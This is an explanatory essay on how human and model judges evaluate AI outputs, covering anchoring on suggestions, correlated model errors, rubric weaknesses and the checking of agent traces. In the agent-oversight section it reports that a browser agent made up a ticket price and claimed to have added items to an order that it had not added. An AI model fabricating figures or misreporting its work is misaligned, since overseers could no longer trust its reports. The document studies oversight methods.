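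A judge must also be willing to use the option. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, so the results don't show how AI advice affects accuracy on average. Access to the advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, whether people had asked for it or simply saw it on the screen. This failure to use an available option is related to anchoring. People with access to the advice were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones restored only part of their caution.

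Models that act as judges can have the same difficulty. In August 2024, Góral and colleagues gave models multiple-choice sums with no correct option. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected or supplied the right answer 99% of the time when warned that the answer might be missing, but only 0.1% of the time without the warning. GPT-4o nearly always picked a wrong option, with or without the warning. These numbers are out of date because much stronger models have replaced both, but the test is easy to repeat on any new judge.

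### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Developers sometimes treat agreement among candidates as a sign that they are right. APEL, for example, gives a query a higher starting probability if Codex wrote it more often. But samples from one model can easily repeat that model's mistakes, and collecting candidates from several models helps less than one might expect.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

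Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Choosing the best models from several developers therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers.

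An invented example shows the effect on a judge's confidence. Two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent and their wrong choices random, an answer they agreed on would be wrong 2% of the time. Now suppose they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12% of all questions, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on is then wrong 9% of the time.

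*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models' legal knowledge. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so voting picked the right answer in only about 86% of the cases where a model had given it.

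Shared errors may not explain the whole gap, because a simple vote counts weak models as much as strong ones. The coverage figure is also inflated, since some of the 15 models can pick the right option by luck. The result is still a reason not to drop an answer just because most models chose another. Disagreement among the candidates gives a judge who can check the law something useful to investigate, but the answer still needs checking when they agree.

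The same problem affects models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as the answer key overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down more accurate models by rejecting their correct answers when its own were wrong.

### Telling the failures apart

Each of these failures leaves different traces, but some appear only if the developer plans a check in advance.

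| Failure | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips | The same judge gives different answers to the same question | Repeat a few questions later, without saying so |
| A shared misunderstanding | Judges agree with one another but miss the same items in the gold standard | Reword the question, or ask someone with a different background |
| No correct candidate | The judge rejects the last remaining candidate, or no candidate fits all the answers | Have an expert write answers to a random sample of tasks and look for a match |
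| An unused "none of these" option | Judges almost never choose it, even on hard tasks | Include some tasks whose candidates are all wrong |
| Errors shared by models | Models agree on answers that the gold standard marks as wrong | Measure how often they agree when they are wrong |

Conflicting answers can come from a slip or a missing candidate. Asking the questions again can help tell them apart, because a conflict caused by a slip will usually disappear, while one caused by a missing candidate will remain. A shared misunderstanding is harder to find because repeating the questions gives the same answers and the agreement figures are high. Finding it requires a gold standard prepared by people who don't share it.

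## How the displayed candidate sways the judge

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to move toward an answer they have already been shown. The name comes from a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that uninformative numbers can shift people's estimates. Berzak, Huang and colleagues report in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) that later experiments also found anchoring among experts, though to a lesser degree.

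Anchoring is a risk whenever a judge works from a machine's output. Someone who translates the event notice from scratch has to work out the date and decide how to write it. An editor who starts from "04/03/2023" only has to decide whether anything looks wrong, and may let the date stand. Selection has the same weakness when the candidates share a mistake. If all of them put the month first, the judge may compare their wording and never think about the date format. Writers make mistakes too, but they cannot copy a candidate they have not seen. Even a bare label, with no persuasive wording, can anchor the judge.

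### Two experiments with different results

Berzak and colleagues tested anchoring with five students at MIT who had studied linguistics, trained for two months and then spent five months analysing learners' English. For every word in a sentence, the students marked its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" is a noun that depends on "need" as its object.

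The researchers made three gold standards for the same 360 sentences, which came from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third and a fourth each corrected the output of a different program, the Turbo parser and the RBG parser respectively. The students swapped roles at random from sentence to sentence. They did not know whether the analysis they corrected came from a person or a program, and they had to delete a mark from every line they approved, which made it harder to skip lines.

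The table shows the percentage of words for which each parser gave the same dependency and relation as the gold standard.

| Gold standard made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's analysis | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers score about equally when the gold standard comes from a person's analysis. Each scores three to four points higher than the other when the gold standard is a corrected version of its own output, so a developer could pick the wrong parser only because the reviewers had started from its output. Each parser also gains two to three points when the reviewers corrected the other parser's output, because the two share some tendencies that differ from the human analyses.

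The scores rise because any mistake that a reviewer misses becomes part of the gold standard, and the parser then gets credit for making it. A rival that analysed the same word correctly loses a point. If a system is wrong on a share *e* of the words and reviewers miss a share *m* of those mistakes, its measured error rate is

e·(1 − m)

Turbo's error rate was 17.7% against the human-based gold standard and 10.8% against reviewers' corrections of its own output. If the human-based gold standard were perfect, the reviewers would have missed about 39% of Turbo's mistakes.

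The human-based version was not perfect, however. For each sentence, the fifth student ranked the competing answers wherever the gold standards differed, without knowing which standard each answer came from. These judges preferred the human-based answer in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the kind of answer. They preferred the parser-based answer in the rest, so some answers that look like missed parser mistakes were probably correct.

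Approvals were worst when only one parser had given the approved answer. In those cases, judges preferred the human-based answer 74% to 85% of the time, compared with 52% to 58% when both parsers had given the approved answer.

Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2022), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found no such loss of quality. Four annotators analysed eight passages of 1,250 words, taken from newspaper articles translated into Czech. For each passage, two worked from scratch and the other two corrected a parser's output. With no other help, they averaged 200 minutes per passage from scratch and 118 minutes when correcting. By the measure used in the table above, their work was 94.5% accurate from scratch and 95.0% when correcting, a difference well within the margin of error.

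Annotators who corrected the parser's output also agreed with each other more than those who started from scratch, with chance-adjusted agreement on relations of 0.99 versus 0.96. Mikulová and colleagues attribute this to the parser's influence on the annotators. Anchoring therefore seems to have occurred in both experiments, but their results differ on whether it did any harm.

| | English experiment | Czech experiment |
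|---|---|---|
| Text | Learners' essays | Translated newspaper articles |
| Parser's accuracy | About 82% | About 91% in an earlier test on similar text |
| From-scratch version | One person writes, another corrects | One person writes |
| Parser-based version | One person corrects | One person corrects |
| Test of quality | Blind ranking of disagreements | Comparison with a gold standard built from all four analyses |
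| Checks | A mark to delete on every line | Automatic rules and a second kind of analysis, in some conditions |

One likely explanation is the amount of human work. In the English experiment, two people had worked on the from-scratch version but only one on each parser-based version, so some of the judges' preference may reflect the second person's work. In the Czech experiment, each version was one person's work.

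The parsers' accuracy probably matters too. The English reviewers had about twice as many mistakes to find, and their sentences contained learners' errors. The Czech parser did somewhat worse in the experiment than in the earlier test, partly because some labelling rules had changed, but its output was still a good starting point for the annotators.

The extra checks do not explain the different results, because the Czech annotators did just as well with the parser as without it when they had no checks. Using both kinds of check together raised accuracy to 96.6% with the parser and 96.8% without it. The Czech gold standard may have slightly favoured the corrected parses, since half of the analyses behind it had started from the parser's output. But the parser's mistakes would normally have led to disagreements with the two people who worked from scratch, and the experts who wrote the guidelines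 settled those disagreements.

The conflict is also smaller than it looks. The English gold standards disagreed on only about 6% of dependencies, so the judges' preference amounts to a net advantage of one or two words in a hundred for the human-based version. The Czech experiment was too small to rule out a loss of about one word in a hundred. It also did not test whether the parser would score higher against a gold standard made only by correcting its own output. Correcting an accurate parser's output may therefore be a good way to produce training data but a bad way to measure the parser's accuracy.

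The later study *Dependency parsing of learner English*, by Huang, Murakami and colleagues, helps explain what reviewers get wrong. Annotators corrected one parser's output for 1,000 sentences, and that parser ranked first of seven when measured against their corrections. The annotators then saw the other parsers' answers wherever these differed and revised their work. Against the revised corrections, the same parser ranked fifth on the same measure.

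The rival answers led to a further correction in only about 1% of cases where the annotators had already changed the first parser's choice of which word another depends on, but a rival parser supplied a better answer in about 12% of cases where they had kept that choice. The annotators' corrections were good, but they had missed some errors. Many of these looked reasonable, such as linking "with the head teacher" to "build" instead of "cooperation" in "build up a better cooperation with the head teacher". A second candidate can therefore reduce anchoring by drawing attention to a choice that the judge had not noticed.

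### Suggestions from language models

Many questions have no single right answer, so a suggestion can more easily change the result. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, workers decided which of 20 themes, such as family influence or mistrust of vaccines, appeared in each of 200 excerpts from discussions in New York. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition.

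The suggestions did not save time. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the comparison is not quite fair because workers who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness. Those workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. But they did about as well as the unaided workers on test questions with clear answers, so there was no sign that their understanding had improved.

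The suggestions greatly changed which labels workers chose. A majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. All five chose the same suggested label 8% of the time when unaided and 38% of the time when the form highlighted it. A researcher who measured only agreement would think the highlighted version had produced much better data.

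The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Unaided workers found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. The scale ran from 0 to 1 and penalised both missing and extra labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The score of Llama 3.1, another language model, rose similarly from 0.44 to 0.79. Taking a majority vote among five people did not prevent the increase, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

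The unaided labels were not necessarily better. Workers agreed only moderately on this task, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes they had overlooked. Experts might also resist suggestions more than crowd workers do. But even if GPT-4's suggestions improved the labels, people who had seen those suggestions could no longer independently test the model.

For questions with a definite answer, researchers can measure how many wrong suggestions people accept. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. On a typical screen, participants read that a company's emissions for a certain year were 533 tonnes "according to the AI" and had to say whether this was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, basing the errors on those that real language models make.

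People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but 31% of errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions. One correct figure also depended on a technical distinction, and only 21% of people accepted it. People thus made most of their mistakes on suggestions they could not check just by finding a number in the table.

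Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Showing people three wrong suggestions at the start, which might have made them more careful, also made no meaningful difference.

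Participants' attitudes to AI made more difference. Those who had expressed favourable views in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions than sceptics. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show how many of these errors participants would have made without them.

### The order of the candidates

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected human comparisons of AI responses. The response shown second won in 41.6% of tasks and the one shown first in 36.5%, with the rest tied. Judges may have remembered the response they read last more clearly, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. The data cannot separate these explanations.

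Showing each pair in both orders avoids this problem. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) reports an experiment that did this, and people showed a bias towards one position in about 20% of comparisons. Someone choosing at random would pick the first response both times in 25% of pairs, so this result is little evidence that people favour a position, though it does suggest that many of their choices were close to guesses.

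A false claim about other people's opinions had a clearer effect in the same experiment. When judges read a made-up statistic, for example that 85% of people preferred one system, they sided with the supposed majority 47% of the time, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

Model judges can be sensitive to order too. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that they kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons after the two responses swapped places, and on average favoured the first response. The bias was strongest in two small models.

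A fixed order can also make results hard to interpret. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered a set of difficult science questions whose correct answer was always the first option. They chose it 38% of the time, compared with 21% for the first option on other question sets, where the order was random. Some may have noticed the pattern, but others may have known the answers.

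The order of the tasks and questions matters as well. One annotator for the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next one seemed more objective. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They marked 40.0% as offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 33.8% under one order of the questions.

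### Countermeasures and what they cost

The most direct protection is for judges to answer before they see the suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators inferred facts about speakers from their words before seeing the model's answers, which could then serve as a second opinion. In one case, the annotators had missed that "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggested a vegetarian speaker, but the model's answer included this inference.

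Writing an answer before seeing the candidates gives up the time that a draft would save. At the speeds in the Czech experiment, it would take at least 70% longer than correcting the parser's output. It can also reduce accuracy if the judge struggles to produce an answer, as happened when programmers testing TiCoder had to supply outputs themselves instead of judging displayed ones. A quicker compromise is to answer only the part that matters most. For example, a judge of the event notice could write down "3 April" before opening the four translations.

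Hiding the source takes almost no effort, but it does not stop anchoring. The students in Berzak and colleagues' study did not know which analyses came from a parser, and they still left many of its answers unchanged. Schroeder and colleagues told some workers that the suggestions came from AI, which made little difference to how often they accepted them. Hiding the source mainly keeps judges' opinions of AI out of their decisions. Unlike hiding other judges' votes, this can be a drawback when the judge's scepticism is useful, as it was for the people checking emissions figures.

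Shuffling the candidates also takes little effort, though it can't help an editor who has only one draft. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) randomised the order of two answers and concealed which one AI had written. In Wang and colleagues' data, the second response won 53% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. If position caused all of that lead, a system that always appeared second would look better than an equally good rival. Shuffling gives each system the advantage half the time, so the advantage cancels out over many comparisons. Individual judgements can still be wrong, and finding those requires showing each pair again in the opposite order, which doubles the work.

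A developer can measure how often judges approve mistakes by planting known errors. Adding 100 to a batch of 1,000 items makes the work 10% longer. If judges catch 80 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 72% and 88%. But the planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones. A developer who planted only swapped digits in the emissions task would have measured a catch rate of 82% and not known that people missed most of the errors involving definitions. Someone also has to remove the planted errors before the data goes into training.

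Planted errors show whether judges are paying attention, but measuring the system fairly requires answers, for just a sample of the text, from people who have not seen its output. If Czech annotators analysed a tenth of the text from scratch and corrected the parser's output for the rest, the total time would rise by about 7%. A sample of 1,000 words would measure an accuracy of 82% to within about 2.4 percentage points, though the margin would be somewhat wider because mistakes cluster in the same sentences. That is precise enough to detect a rise of nearly seven points like Turbo's. The corrected text can still be used for training.

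To save more time, Berzak and colleagues propose having people review the answers on which several parsers agree and write the rest from scratch. They did not test this, but it would put the most effort into the answers that reviewers had been worst at checking. The saving depends on the systems making different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same ones, so the from-scratch sample should include some items on which all the models agree.

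## Judging long and open-ended outputs part by part

Yes-or-no questions work well for grammar partly because grammatical analyses are unusually easy to judge. Software can list the candidates, and normally exactly one is right. The judge can answer each question by looking at a few words, and together the answers rule out all but one analysis. Most outputs that people want from AI systems fail to meet at least two of these conditions. The last row of the table covers agents, which are systems that carry out tasks through actions such as opening web pages or editing files.

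| | Can anyone list the candidates? | Is exactly one right? | Can a judge decide each question locally? | Do the answers settle the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical analysis | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of a story | No | No, many are good | Partly, but the evidence may be anywhere in the story | No, every sentence can be true and the ending missing |
| Medical reply | No | No, several may be acceptable | Partly, but a safe dose may depend on the patient's history | No, the questions may not cover the error |
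| Proof | No | No, but each proof is either valid or not | Mostly, one step at a time | Yes, if the questions cover every step |
| Agent's completed task | No | Sometimes, but it may depend on unstated assumptions | Partly, but the agent may have missed a better source | No, each action can look sensible and the result be wrong |

A proof comes closest to the grammatical case. If every step follows from earlier ones and the last step is the theorem, the proof is valid. But the experts who graded proofs for Hard2Verify found that a single step can take a long time to check.

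Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on coding agents, point out that agents' changes to a program tend to be longer than the reference solutions, so a reviewer has more to read. Tests could break the review into yes-or-no questions, but developers rarely write them in advance. The AI usually writes the tests along with the code, so a passed test is not independent evidence, and the reviewer first has to check that the test matches what the user wanted.

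When nobody can list the candidates, an answer can only count for or against the output being judged, whereas in grammar it eliminates other candidates.

### How rubrics turn answers into a score

A rubric is a list of separate criteria, each of which the judge marks as met or not met. Software can derive discriminants from the differences between candidates, but somebody has to think of a rubric's criteria, often before seeing any output. Each criterion is worth a number of points, and a common way to calculate the score is

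score = points for the criteria met / total points for all the desirable criteria

For HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation that describe desirable and undesirable features of a response. Undesirable features, such as recommending an unnecessary drug, have negative points, which reduce the numerator of the score.

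*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for writing rubrics for more general requests. Two annotators separately write yes-or-no criteria from the request alone, so that they can't tailor the criteria to a particular answer. A senior reviewer then merges the two lists and removes anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential. The final rubric has 2 to 10 criteria, most often 4 to 6. Some come straight from the request, but others have to be inferred. For example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks even if the request doesn't mention them.

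The choice of criteria makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. They favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer looked more impressive because it was longer or better formatted. Seven language models then judged the pairs. Without a rubric, the models picked the better answer 39% to 57% of the time. This rose only to between 47% and 60% when they wrote their own rubrics, but to between 73% and 85% when they used rubrics written by people.

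A bad rubric can reverse a verdict. For example, one request read "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing information and ask for it, while the model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead. An answer that made up a rate of 3% passed the model's rubric, and an answer that asked for the rate failed it.

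Even with good criteria, a developer has to decide how much each one should count. If the score is a simple total, an answer can make up for failing an essential requirement by meeting several minor ones. Judges sometimes excuse such a failure even when they aren't adding up points. In one case, the human-written rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. A model judge wrote that one answer didn't supply it, but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. When scores are totaled, a developer can guard against this problem by requiring an answer to meet the essential criteria before it earns any points.

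### Full marks for a dangerous answer

Suppose an adult asks what to take for a mild headache, and a rubric awards up to 12 points. One reply recommends 2,000 mg of paracetamol every four hours, or 12,000 mg a day. The usual adult limit is 4,000 mg a day, and an overdose this large can cause serious liver damage. Another reply gives a safe dose but doesn't mention symptoms that need urgent care.

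| Criterion | Points | Dangerous reply | Safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a suitable painkiller | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| States a dose and how often to take it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warns about other products that contain paracetamol | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 8 |

The judge has answered every question correctly, yet the dangerous reply scores 100% and the safe one 67%. Rewording the second criterion as "States a safe dose" would take 2 points from the dangerous reply, but it would still win with 83%. Only a much larger penalty, such as 10 further points for an unsafe dose, would put it behind. Even that penalty could miss a reply that gives the right dose but adds that heavy drinkers can safely take it too.

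In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often real medical rubrics have this weakness. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from HealthBench and two similar collections. Another model then inserted a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient should not take, and a model grader scored both versions on the same rubric. The score often stayed the same. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

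Criteria that named specific medical facts were the most useful. In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used highly detailed rubrics to compare correct answers with false ones. When they removed the criteria that checked facts, the share of ties among the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error also helped, but somebody had to anticipate the error, and the new criteria flagged some of the original answers too.

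The graders in these tests were models. A doctor would probably notice a hundredfold overdose, but could not record it on a form with only the original criteria. A final question such as "Is anything else seriously wrong?" would give the doctor a place to report it, although it would bring back some of the overall judgement that the rubric was meant to replace.

### Do smaller questions make people more reliable?

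The best-known evidence for asking small questions comes from research on summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles for faithfulness, meaning that a summary contains nothing its source doesn't support. Some judges gave each summary a single rating. Others decided whether the source supported each clause, and the share of supported clauses became the score. Three people judged each summary in each format.

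For the story summaries, the standard deviation between judges' scores on a 100-point scale fell from 18.5 points when they gave each summary a single rating to 6.8 when they rated it clause by clause. For the biomedical summaries it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the software had to copy less of the original wording.

Part of this improvement comes from averaging many judgements, which cancels out much of the random error. A summary of about 230 words has perhaps 25 clauses. Judges who tossed a coin for each clause would produce worthless scores, yet the standard deviation would be only about 10 points, well below 18.5. Two other results are better evidence that the clause scores were meaningful. Both formats ranked the summarising systems in the same order, and in a separate test with 50 planted errors and 50 unaltered clauses, judges were right 93% of the time. However,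 the planted errors were wrong names and reversed statements, which may be easier to spot than a subtle misreading of the plot.

Krishna and colleagues tried highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause, but accuracy stayed at 92% to 93%, even when the researchers chose the highlights by hand. The highlights saved time on the first few clauses but made little difference overall, because judges soon got to know the story. Most of the judges the researchers questioned said that the highlights could not replace reading the whole source. Judging was also slow, typically taking 41 seconds per clause, or about 17 minutes for 25 clauses.

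Judging a random half of the clauses preserved most of the ranking of the summaries (a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores). This is a sensible way to reduce the work of comparing systems whose summaries contain many errors, but a poor way to approve a particular summary, because a judge who checks half the clauses will miss a single false one half the time. Krishna and colleagues also gave every clause equal weight and tested only faithfulness, so a summary could score 100% even if it omitted a major event, such as a murder.

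Yes-or-no questions in medical rubrics can still be matters of opinion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether replies met particular criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so pairs who answered at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35% of cases. The physicians therefore agreed more often than chance, but by a smaller margin than "77.5% agreement" suggests.

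Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the answers, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

When a conversation left out relevant context or was ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. The odds were no higher when the medical evidence itself was unsettled. Developers could therefore reduce some disagreement by supplying the missing details, although Borgohain and Mariathas found that this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions per group and also found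 substantial but uneven agreement. Difficult replies were often broadly plausible but did not state details such as follow-up plans or when to seek emergency care.

Newer studies differ on whether raters agree more on detailed criteria or on overall ratings. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two actors playing patients went through the same ten scenarios with doctors and two AI systems. The actors' rankings were more consistent on narrow criteria written for each case than on several of the broad ratings, with a correlation of 0.915 for the total rubric score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for students' written answers. Human raters disagreed on most of the individual economics criteria but often agreed more on the overall score, and the results were similar for the medical tasks.

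This may be because the medical criteria described specific behaviour, such as whether the doctor carried out a certain examination, while the raters of students' answers seem to have differed on what counted as meeting a criterion. Overall scores can also hide disagreement. If one judge fails an essay only for its evidence and another only for its reasoning, they may both award three points out of four. A developer can still use such scores to rank systems, but they don't show what to fix.

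Researchers often leave out the details needed to tell how common these problems are. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people had judged long texts. They looked for 20 pieces of information that would help others interpret or repeat the work. The median paper included 7, and none included all 20. Only about half explained how judges should apply the ratings, and 46% reported how often judges agreed. The most common number of judges was three.

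The survey itself applied a rubric to long documents, and its questions were about as factual as rubric questions get, such as whether a paper reported its judges' pay. After several weeks of training, the annotators still matched the lead researchers on only 81% of yes-or-no answers, a score of 0.51 after adjusting for chance. The comparison covered only five papers, but it suggests that people can disagree even about whether a paper contains a piece of information.

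### Checking an agent's finished task

An agent usually keeps a trace, a record of its actions, explanations and screenshots. In principle, a person can use the trace to check the work step by step. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

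In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could intervene whenever they liked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common mistake was that the agent made up an estimate when it couldn't find the child's price, which happened six times. Only three participants noticed, and none of them then got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

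Reading the trace could also mislead people. One participant read that the agent had added three items to a pizza order and believed it, but the basket contained only two. Participants found the traces repetitive and too long, and several looked closely only if the final answer seemed odd, so they had no reason to check when the agent made a plausible guess at a ticket price.

The second study compared three shorter displays for checking finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A written explanation linked its claims to screenshots. The third, called a specification, worked much like a rubric. It listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements the answer had to meet, with ticks beside the requirements the agent had apparently fulfilled.

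| | Flowchart | Written explanation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict when the agent's answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right verdict overall | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time in seconds | 391 | 390 | 525 |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so some of these differences may be due to the tasks. Participants' reasons are still informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up a price without showing that it read the wrong line. Participants also liked seeing the assumptions, which raise questions that someone following only the agent's steps would not think to ask.

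For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace, so that clicking on a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four finished answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% |
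| Average time in seconds | 233 | 221 |
| Time to reject a wrong answer, in seconds | 271 | 230 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose by two verdicts with the new display, from 35 right out of 48 to 37. The averages reported for each kind of verdict imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. False acceptances matter most for oversight, and the new display's only measurable effect on them was to make people more confident in their mistakes. That rise in confidence is also the clearest difference in the study, although its margin of error only just excludes no change. With so few participants, the time savings could easily be due to chance.

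The ticks may partly explain this. The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Participants also had no good way to check what the agent had left out, such as a more reliable website. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

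### When specialists can only rule an answer out

Some outputs are hard to check because no single person knows enough. A heart specialist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what illness the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgements.

Their method applies to questions with *K* options, each of which belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks them whether the correct option is in their field. A yes reveals the correct option. Because the choice is random, a no is equally likely to rule out any one of the *K* − 1 wrong options.

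Suppose the model answers correctly with probability *A*. Among the questions where the specialist said no, the model is wrong with probability 1 − *A*, and its wrong answer then has a 1 in *K* − 1 chance of being the option that the specialist ruled out. If *q* is how often the model's answer is the one ruled out, then *q* = (1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1), and therefore

A = 1 − (K − 1)·q

For example, suppose a model diagnoses 800 patients whose illnesses each belong to one of four fields. A specialist chosen at random for each patient will be the right one about a quarter of the time, which gives about 200 yeses and 600 noes. If the noes rule out the model's answer in 60 of the 600 cases, *q* is 0.10 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. The model avoided the excluded field in 90% of those cases, but that figure overstates its accuracy because most of its wrong answers were in fields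 that nobody had asked about.

A "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the estimate is less precise. With 600 noes, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, compared with less than 4 for 600 known answers. In general, it takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* noes to match the precision of one known answer. That is about 4 noes in this example, but 71 with 16 options (*K* = 16) and a model that is right 20% of the time (*A* = 0.2).

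The 200 yeses help because they show the correct answers for those patients. If the model got 144 of them right, its accuracy on those patients is 72%. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates and give more weight to the more precise one. Here the result is about 71%, plus or minus about 5 points.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing sets of questions. On questions from a medical licensing exam, the model GPT-5-nano scored 92.7% against the full answer key, and the average estimate from three samples of 300 noes was also 92.7%. On a broader test called MMLU-Pro, the average estimate was 77% and the full-key score was 78%, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points. Combining yeses and noes made the estimates much steadier. They also used the noes to guide a search for better agent designs, and the resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on three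 sets of questions.

No specialists took part, however. The researchers generated the yeses and noes from the known answers, so the tests show that the mathematics works when specialists never make mistakes. In the example with 800 patients, if the right specialist mistakenly says no 5% of the time, 10 yeses become noes. In about 7 of those cases, the specialist has ruled out a correct model answer. The estimate from the noes then falls from 70% to 67%.

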